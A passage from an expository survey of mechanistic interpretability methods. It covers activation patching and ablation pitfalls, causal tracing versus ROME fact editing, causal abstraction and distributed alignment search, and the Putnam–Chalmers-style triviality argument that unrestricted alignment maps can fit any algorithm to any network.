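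The law held only between λ = −1 and λ = 1, and the response flattened outside that range. Many smooth curves look nearly straight over a short range, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might also fit. But the gradual response is evidence against the idea that a component stays inactive until the main one fails.

### Why a missing effect does not show a missing cause

When either of two components is enough to produce an output, ablating just one doesn't change it, as in the earlier network that outputs the sign of a + b. Suppose that components a and b are both on in a "clean" run, which shows the behaviour, and both off in a "corrupted" run, which doesn't. *Noising*, or patching out, copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary. *Denoising*, or patching in, copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test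 whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Denoising either component alone therefore reveals its effect, while noising either one alone doesn't.

| Network | Patch out a alone | Patch in a alone |
|---|---|---|
| y = a OR b | y stays on | y turns on |
| y = a AND b | y turns off | y stays off |

Patching out therefore misses the components of an OR, and patching in misses the components of an AND. Patching in also makes late components seem responsible for what earlier ones computed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then activates on the combination. Patching in the neuron's activation is enough to restore "Prize", because that activation already reflects the information the head copied.

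*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates these problems to philosophers' puzzles about causation. When two people throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would have broken it, the shattering is *overdetermined*, as in the OR example. The backup heads are closer to *preemption*, in which one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle if the first had missed. Ablating the first cause can reveal a preempted one, but with overdetermination there is no obvious cause to ablate first.

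Component A may also affect component B, and B the output, without A affecting the output overall. In another of Mueller's examples, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder doesn't save the hiker. Requiring every part of a circuit to affect the output would exclude A, even if A explains how B arises. Mueller found this in a small language model continuing numbered lists. Tracing what affects a feature that represents "the next item", rather than what affects the output, revealed earlier features for individual numbers and increasing sequences that the original circuit had left out.

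Mueller recommends injecting activations as well as ablating them, using more varied data, and intervening on groups of components. But Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in large language models, and that several causes usually add up in these models, so each has some measurable effect. Wang and colleagues found that removing any one MLP after the first did little harm to the IOI task, but removing all of them destroyed performance. This could mean that the MLPs are interchangeable or that each makes a small contribution, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

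Wang and colleagues also looked for missing parts directly. They removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and calculated

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is the average logit difference. If C contains everything the model uses, this should be small for every K. It was small when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. The circuit can therefore reproduce most of the behaviour and still omit parts that the model falls back on.

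*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### Zeros, averages and other inputs

Ablating a component requires choosing what to replace its output with. Suppose a head outputs 11 when the answer is "Mary" and 9 when it is "John", and the rest of the network subtracts 10 and uses the result. The constant 10 might indicate that the answer is a name, and the remaining 1 or −1 might indicate which name it is.

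| Replacement | Head's output | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | +1 |
| Average | 10 | 0 |
| Value from a "John" sentence | 9 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 |

Averaging removes only the choice between the names. *Resampling* takes a value from another input, so it replaces one choice with another, or changes nothing if both inputs have the same answer. Setting the value to zero also removes the constant and pushes the remainder far outside its normal range. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, the four rows are at λ = 1, 0, −1 and −10.

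*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which automates the backward search for circuits, reports the objection that replacing activations with either zeros or averages can take a model too far from activations that actually occur. Mueller cites an example in which two neurons' joint activations lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which no input produces.

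Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices matter for the IOI circuit. They varied whether they replaced a head's whole output or only particular connections, whether they used averages or resampled values, and whether they ablated at every word position. Some choices raised the circuit's score from the original 87% to above 100%, and others lowered it to below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does, and one below 0% means it favours the wrong name.

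The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, dividing the averages gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages gives 125%. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, so a circuit with a good average score can still fail to explain many prompts.

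Miller and colleagues then studied a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program rather than trained, so its workings were known. It outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero shows that the model needs it. The two methods test different things, so the choice between them depends on what the explanation should cover. In the IOI task, zero ablation is suitable if the explanation should include how the model decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only cover which name the model outputs.

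### Locating a fact and editing it

Finding where a model stores a fact seems useful for changing that fact. *Causal tracing* is a form of patching in. It adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, restores the original activations at one place, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns:

tracing effect = (P(restored) − P(noised)) / (P(original) − P(noised))

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 after noise was added. If restoring a layer brought it back to 0.5, the tracing effect would be about 0.54. The largest average effects across many facts were in early to middle MLP layers. This finding guided the design of ROME, which edits a fact by changing the weights of one such layer.

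Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact at a given layer works better when the tracing effect there is larger. They took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J got right, used ROME to replace each with a falsehood at various layers, and measured how close the edit brought the false answer's probability to 1. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful where tracing effects were larger, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was near zero.

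| Used to predict the success of an edit | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. Much of the predictive power of layer choice therefore probably comes from the last layer working poorly. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another model, another dataset, and a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

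They also tried making the editing task more like tracing. Besides inserting a falsehood, they tested:

- restoring the answer that the model gave to the noised prompt;
- erasing the fact;
- strengthening the fact;
- forcing the correct answer from a noised prompt.

Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing effects explained at most 3.2% more of the variance than the choice of layer alone. The relationship was clearest when the task was to force the correct answer from a noised prompt, the same kind of input that tracing uses. Even then, editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

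An edit can work in a layer where the fact isn't stored. Transformer layers add their outputs to a running total, so a strong enough edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. If layer 3 adds 4 to the score for "France", an edit that makes layer 10 add 9 to the score for "Sweden" will give "Sweden" the higher score without changing layer 3. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, but they find this puzzling because later layers normally depend on getting the right information from earlier ones. Mueller suggests that causes missed by single interventions may be part of the explanation.

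Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a run, whereas the question in editing is where changing the weights would best alter the answer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. It did help show the importance of the subject's last word, and ROME works better there than at other words. But researchers had often used a successful edit to confirm a claim about location, and if the two questions differ, that confirmation is poor because the same edit might have worked elsewhere.

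### Counting the explanations that pass

With a large model, researchers usually stop after finding one circuit that passes their tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to search for every circuit that passes. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute XOR with different intermediate steps, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

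They first searched for circuits, keeping each candidate that still computed XOR perfectly when everything outside it was removed. For each circuit they kept, they counted the ways to read its neurons as logic gates whose values fit the network's computation. This gave 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. The second search started from just two candidate algorithms. They looked for neurons whose activations could stand for an algorithm's intermediate steps, and tested them by swapping values in the algorithm and the network together, a method covered in the next section. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

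The table gives the median number of explanations in networks trained to compute a single logic gate.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Starting from circuits | Starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

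These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Adding an idle neuron to a perfect circuit yields another perfect circuit, and the same algorithm in two places counts twice. Keeping only the simplest circuits would remove many duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues found that choosing by simplicity still did not leave a single explanation. The circuit test is also lenient because it checks only the final output. However, the matches that started from algorithms had to hold under interventions, and they still weren't unique.

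Whether this is a problem depends on what an explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps predict or control the network. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Claiming to have found *the* algorithm in a network requires stricter criteria. This question of identifiability comes up again later.

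Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask instead whether two networks have the same interpretation, without first stating what it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all such networks, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. Over n rounds with two comparisons each, they count the number of times s that its own variant is at least as close, and compute

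congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the interpretations are the same, the variant should win about half the comparisons, so s/n and congruity are both near 1. If the variant always wins, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on networks built to decide whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On the IOI task, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family of language models, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

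To make the IOI variants, however, they altered components that earlier studies had placed outside the circuit. If those studies had settled on a different circuit that passed the same tests, the variants would have been different too. High congruity also doesn't show which algorithm two networks share. To identify it, a researcher still has to propose an algorithm and match its steps to activations.

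## Learning where a hypothesised variable sits

*Causal abstraction* defines an algorithm as matching a network if changing a step of the algorithm and changing the activations matched to that step have corresponding effects.

The standard example is the *hierarchical equality* task, which psychologists use to test relational reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The answer is yes for (apple, apple, pear, pear) and (apple, pear, plum, fig), but no for (apple, pear, fig, fig). An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, E₁ for whether the first two objects are the same and E₂ for whether the last two are, and answers yes if E₁ and E₂ are equal.

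### Intervening and translating in either order

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and uses τ to translate the resulting activations into values of the algorithm's variables. On the right, the researcher uses ω to translate the intervention into one on the algorithm, then runs the algorithm with it. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if both orders give the same result for every permitted intervention. If the only permitted interventions were choices of input, a match would show much less about how the network computes its answers.

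The simplest translation gives each variable its own set of neurons. The sets don't overlap, and some neurons may go unused. An algorithm that meets the condition this way is a *constructive abstraction* of the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show that every such translation amounts to dropping the unused neurons, merging each set into one variable, and merging activation values that stand for the same thing.

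Most possible activation values never occur, so researchers usually test the condition with *interchange interventions*. They run the algorithm on a base input, but set one variable to the value it takes on a source input. They make the same swap in the network by activation patching. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's, and it is 100% for a perfect abstraction.

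### A small network worked through

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that implements the algorithm for inputs of 0 or 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and the layers are

h = ReLU(xW₁), k = ReLU(hW₂), y = ReLU(kW₃)

| Row | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | −1, 1, 0, 1 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0, 0, −1, 1 | −1, 1, 0, 1 | −0.99 |

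The first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1. Their sum p is therefore 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". The sum q of h₃ and h₄ does the same for the second pair. The remaining layers give

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

If both pairs match, y is 0. If only one does, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither does, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no. The minus signs in W₃ are necessary because with +0.99, two unequal pairs would give 1.98, which wrongly means no.

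We match the algorithm to the network by assigning E₁ to h₁ and h₂, assigning E₂ to h₃ and h₄, and leaving out the second layer. E₁ is "same" when h₁ = h₂. The table shows one interchange intervention on E₁.

| Run | E₁, E₂ | Algorithm's answer | h | k | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | same, different | No | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 |
| Source (1, 0, 0, 0) | different, same | No | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 |
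| Base with E₁ from source | different, different | Yes | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |

The network outputs no on both inputs but yes after the swap, as the algorithm predicts, so the swap can't have worked by carrying over the source's output. The network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction for all 256 combinations of base and source, because the later layers depend on h₁ and h₂ only through their sum.

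A slightly wrong assignment can still score fairly well. Suppose we assign E₁ to h₁ alone and take (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source. The two values in its first pair differ, but the difference shows up in h₂, so copying h₁ changes nothing and the network still outputs no. Over all 256 combinations, this assignment has an IIA of 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Changing coordinates first

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1:

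h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive output means yes

The hypothesised algorithm copies each input and then combines the copies. The first layer's weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each neuron's activation depends on both inputs. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates, r₁ and r₂, that equal the original inputs. If the network keeps a separate copy of the first input, replacing its value from the base input (0, 1) with its value from the source input (1, 1) should change the answer from no to yes.

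| Run | (h₁, h₂) | (r₁, r₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0, 1) | −1.20 |
| Source | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) | 0.08 |
| Base with h₁ from source | (0.60, 0.94) | (0.88, 0.68) | −0.26 |
| Base with r₁ from source | (0.60, 1.28) | (1, 1) | 0.08 |

Swapping the rotated coordinate gives the right answer, but swapping the neuron does not. An algorithm is a *distributed abstraction* of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after such a change of coordinates. The function that changes the coordinates, called the *alignment map*, must be invertible so that a researcher can swap values in the new coordinates and then convert the result back to neuron activations.

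An invertible map can still compute part of the algorithm itself. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for hierarchical equality whose two intermediate values are E₁ and the final answer. The circuit computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and no part of it holds E₂. But comparing the two values yields E₂, because E₁ equals the final answer exactly when the second pair match. Replacing the final answer with the result of this comparison is invertible, which makes the algorithm an abstraction of the circuit. Many people would still deny that the circuit uses that algorithm. This map is nonlinear, and the next section covers what happens when such maps are allowed without limit.

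### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed learning it, in a method called *distributed alignment search* (DAS):

1. Propose an algorithm, and choose a layer of the network and a number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Draw many base and source inputs, make the swap in the algorithm, and record the output it predicts.
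3. Rotate the network's activations for both inputs, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotate back.
4. Let the rest of the network compute its output, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the predicted output more probable. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. Measure IIA on pairs of inputs that played no part in the training.

They tried this on networks that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. Each object was a random vector, and the networks were perfectly accurate on objects they had never seen. The table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer for three algorithms that would each solve the task.

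| Intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair match | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| Whether the first pair match | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

None of the neuron assignments they tried worked, but a rotation matched the algorithm perfectly. The search covered only groups of adjacent neurons and evidently missed better options, since the neurons closest to the rotation scored 73%. Sutter and colleagues later added neurons one at a time, choosing those that helped most, but this also generally did worse than a rotation.

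The figures in the table were measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation, without the last step of the method. Overfitting is unlikely to explain them, because the rotation of 16 neurons has only 120 free parameters and was trained on 640,000 pairs. Sutter and colleagues also found a similar pattern on held-out pairs. In both studies, IIA for the first two algorithms was much lower by the third layer.

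A perfect IIA does not establish what the subspace represents. In a second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a BERT model that classifies whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differ in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". The proposed algorithm checks whether the first word implies the second, and reverses the result if the sentences contain a negation. DAS matched both variables with an IIA of 100% in layer 9.

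They then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the relation between the words, and could swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace apparently held the identities of both words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the first test would give the same result whether the subspace stored the words or only their relation. In the hierarchical equality networks, the same check for the identity of an object scored only 51%, so there is better evidence that the subspace there represents sameness itself.

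### Price comparison in Alpaca

DAS needs the researcher to choose the size of each subspace, and trying every size is too slow for a large model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the size learnable in a version called Boundless DAS. Each variable gets the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries, b and b′. Coordinate number c has the weight

m = sigmoid((c − b) / β) × sigmoid((b′ − c) / β)

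and its new value is m times the source value plus 1 − m times the base value. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At first β is large, so the edges are soft and gradient descent can move them. As β shrinks during training, m approaches 1 between the boundaries and 0 elsewhere.

They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted it to answer yes if an amount lay between two prices and no otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. The table gives the highest IIA they found at any layer and word position for each of four possible algorithms. The last column shows roughly what a random rotation scores.

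| Intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| The range as a whole | 72% | 60% |

The first two algorithms are compatible, because a model that checks both limits also checks the lower one. IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects an error. High scores appeared around layer 10 at the position just after the amount, and again at the last word position, as if the model had made the comparison and then copied the result to the position where it answers. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the dimensions.

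Wu and colleagues also tested whether the rotations worked in new conditions without retraining. A rotation trained on the range $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 94% on that range and 95% on the range $2.51 to $5.51. When they put irrelevant text before the instruction, or had Alpaca answer "True" or "False", IIA for the algorithm with two limits was 83%. Alpaca's own accuracy was 84% in both cases. These results are stronger evidence than the original score, because a rotation that only pushed the output towards "yes" would have been little use when the answer was "True".

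The poor scores for the other two algorithms are weaker evidence because, as Wu and colleagues note, DAS can miss a variable that the network encodes in a highly non-linear way. They also could compare only the algorithms they had thought of.

### Why this is still supervised search

DAS seemed to avoid the main problem with probes, which is that a powerful probe can compute the property itself. The rotation in DAS only determines what to copy from one run to the other, and the network's own layers have to turn the result into an output. Sutter and colleagues describe the hope behind such methods, which is that if intervening on a representation changes behaviour predictably, the researcher has found how the network really encodes the feature.

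But DAS trains the rotation on the answers that the algorithm predicts. For Alpaca, the rotation is a matrix with 16.8 million entries. Gradient descent can find any subspace that produces the right outputs, and that subspace may work for a different reason than the researcher supposes. The risk is greater when the algorithm has one variable that fully determines the answer. Each swap should then produce the source's answer, so the experiment lacks the safeguard in the worked example, where the right answer after the swap differed from both original answers.

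Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measured how much this freedom contributes. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, most of them with pairs such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". For each method, they found one direction a, scaled to length 1, and replaced the base activations with

h′ = h_base + (a·h_source − a·h_base)a

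They scored the effect as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap changed the odds between the two words. If a model favours "is" by 9 to 1 before the swap and "are" by 9 to 1 afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 81, so the score is 4.4.

They then borrowed Hewitt and Liang's control tasks from probing. They replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give", so a singular source should produce "dog" and a plural one "give". No language model has learned such a rule. The last three columns of the table give the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control, averaged over all tasks.

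| Pythia model | DAS | Linear probe | Difference in means | DAS minus control | Probe minus control | Means minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS had by far the largest effects, but in the largest model only a quarter of its effect remained after subtracting the control, less than remained for the linear probe. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage of DAS comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

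The comparison is somewhat uneven. The control keeps the same two groups of sentences and changes only the words the network should produce for them. A probe learns to separate the groups without seeing those words, so it cannot learn to produce "give". The control therefore measures how freely a method can attach a real distinction to an arbitrary output. Hewitt and Liang's random tags instead measured whether a probe could learn a distinction that the network had never made.

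*CausalGym* also provides evidence that the location of an effect is more trustworthy than its size. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS and probes largely agreed on which word positions mattered at each layer, but DAS found larger effects everywhere.

### Scores on random networks

A network with random weights has learned no algorithm, so if DAS scores highly on one, the score must come from the search itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran DAS on random networks for hierarchical equality. IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose once it was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as a sign that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure, but their result also implies that larger networks give DAS more random structure to exploit.

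In a LLaMA model of Alpaca's size with random weights, Wu and colleagues found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, barely above the 66% that always giving the most common answer would score. They also found subspaces that pushed the random model towards "dog" and "give". But the alignments scored 0% on every transfer test that Alpaca had passed, and 0% on a second random model. *CausalGym* also reports that DAS found effects in an untrained Pythia model.

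Transfer tests are therefore a useful safeguard, and Geiger and colleagues argue that they matter more as search methods become more powerful and better able to overfit. They also cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. An altered price task, for example, might use Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

### Limiting what the search may learn

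Another safeguard is to give the search less freedom. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) does this by avoiding a learned rotation. It describes each intervention, whether on the algorithm or on a part of the network, by its effects on the output. It then pairs the algorithm's interventions with the network's using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets with the least total mismatch. This gave accurate interventions on hierarchical equality, binary addition and multiple-choice questions.

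The same matching can also narrow down where to run DAS. Guided this way, DAS was about as accurate as a full search and took roughly a twentieth of the time on the multiple-choice task. This makes it faster to compare many layers and positions, but DAS can still fit a rotation just as flexibly wherever it runs. Matching without DAS doesn't allow new directions to be invented, but it still depends on the outputs of an algorithm the researcher proposed. A part of the network can match a variable because it has the right effect on the output, whatever information it carries.

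## Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. Philosophers of mind had already discovered how much this freedom permits. Many hoped to explain minds as computations, so they had to say when a physical system runs a particular program. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that under one natural criterion, which requires only that the system's states correspond to the program's states under some mapping, a rock runs every program.

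### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument concerns *finite-state automata*, which consist of a list of states and rules for which state follows which. Suppose the automaton has no inputs and alternates between states A and B. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings always affect it.
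2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. Let s₁ to s₇ be the sets of total states that the rock passes through in each stage.
3. Define the physical state a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
4. Map a to A and b to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

Grouping the stages differently makes them match any other automaton without inputs. The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that a wall runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation.

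A rock can't implement an automaton with inputs and outputs unless it responds to inputs in the right way. For these automata, Putnam claimed only that a system implements every automaton that shares its input–output behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that each receive a number. The first always outputs 0. The second works out whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If Putnam is right, the first machine also implements the second's automaton. This version of the argument is the closest to interpretability research, where the network usually gives the right answers already and researchers ask which algorithm produces them.

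### Chalmers' demand for structure

Chalmers objects that an automaton's rules cover what would happen as well as what did happen. With slightly different weather, the rock might have been in neither a nor b at 12:03. If the automaton also has a rule that state C leads to state D, Putnam's mapping gives C no physical counterpart. The rock matches only a *trace*, the sequence of states in one run. Chalmers does not object to odd groupings such as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", because it is hard to draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

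In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) responded by defending the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. A trace is not enough for neural networks, because researchers can intervene on them and see what happens in other cases.

But Chalmers goes on to show that requiring the right counterfactuals excludes little. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably steps through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can use dial position 1 for the run that starts in A, position 2 for a run that starts in C, and so on. Each combination of clock state and dial position then stands for a state of the automaton, and would reliably lead to the right next state. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs.

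A clock's state doesn't depend on inputs, so for automata with inputs Chalmers replaces the clock with a memory that records every input. The record determines which state the automaton would be in, so we can map each record to the corresponding state. The machine that always outputs 0 then implements the prime tester, provided it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. In an injective network, each layer's activations identify the input, so every layer contains a similar record.

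Chalmers' solution is to use automata whose states have several parts, where each part's next value depends on the current values of the others. A system implements such an automaton only if it has a separate physical region for each part and every combination of the parts' values leads to the right next state, even combinations that never occur in an ordinary run.

This greatly increases the storage that the memory trick needs. Suppose three parts hold the records a, b and c, and each adds the new input I to its own record, giving aI, bI and cI. The first part's new record contains nothing about b or c, although its next value may depend on them. To get every combination right, all three parts must record abcI. The records then triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No realistic system could do this. Chalmers concedes that such a machine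 is still logically possible and would wrongly count as an implementation, and he leaves open what condition would exclude it.

The parts must be separate regions because otherwise an arbitrary mapping from the state of the whole system could define them. Chalmers shows that anything that implements an automaton without parts would then also implement the corresponding one with parts, so requiring parts would add no constraint. An unrestricted alignment map is such a mapping because it can combine all the activations in a layer before dividing the result into variables.

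### What the theorem assumes

Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network, under some invertible alignment map, if five assumptions hold.

| Assumption | What it means | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could number all possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | For text and digital images, but not for inputs that can be any real number |
| Injectivity | In every layer, different inputs give different activations | For standard transformers, but not for every network |
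| Surjectivity | In every layer, each possible output is the clear winner for some setting of the activations | Apparently for most language models in practice, though it can fail in theory |
| Enough room | Each variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer | For most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
| Correct answers | The network solves the task on every input | Only for networks that have mastered the task |

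The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those that copy values produced by earlier interchange interventions.

Geiger and colleagues point out that this result is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, although Sutter and colleagues do not mention the philosophical debate. The match holds even under interventions, whereas researchers had presumed that requiring the right causal and counterfactual relations would prevent such results.

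### The proof with four inputs

Suppose a network receives two digits, each 0 or 1, and outputs whether they are equal. One of its layers has two neurons. The first, h₁, is +1 if the digits are equal and −1 if they are not. The second, h₂, is a different number for each of the four possible inputs. The rest of the network outputs yes if h₁ is positive and no otherwise, and does not use h₂.

The proposed algorithm copies the first digit into a variable V, then compares V with the second digit. This is a poor description of the layer, which has already worked out the answer and has nothing left to compare. But we can still match the algorithm to it perfectly. We start by choosing new coordinates, r₁ and r₂, that each identify the input:

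| Input | (h₁, h₂) | (r₁, r₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (+1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 0, 1 | (−1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 1, 0 | (−1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 1, 1 | (+1, 4) | (4, 4) |

We match r₁ to V and leave r₂ unmatched. An interchange intervention on V takes r₁ from the source input and keeps r₂ from the base input. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), this gives the coordinates (4, 2), which no input produces. We can still recover both inputs from these coordinates, and therefore what the algorithm would answer. V is now 1 and the second digit is 1, so the answer is yes.

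To finish the intervention, the map has to turn (4, 2) back into activations. So far it only has to handle the four pairs in the table, so we are free to choose. We pick activations that no input uses and that make the network answer yes, such as (+1, 5). The same method works for other combinations:

| Base | Source | New coordinates | Algorithm's answer | Activations we choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
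| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | (4, 2) | Yes | (+1, 5) |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | (1, 3) | Yes | (+1, 6) |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | (3, 1) | No | (−1, 7) |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | (2, 4) | No | (−1, 8) |

We can treat all 12 combinations of two different inputs this way. When base and source are the same, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual correct answer. IIA is therefore 100%. The map is invertible because each combination gets its own activations, and we can pair up the remaining points in any one-to-one way.

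The variable can even be meaningless. For example, V could store the result of a coin toss made once for each of the four inputs. The algorithm gives the right answer if V matches the toss for its current input, and the wrong answer otherwise. In ordinary runs V always matches, so the algorithm solves the task. After a swap V sometimes doesn't match, and the map only has to pick activations that produce the same wrong answer.

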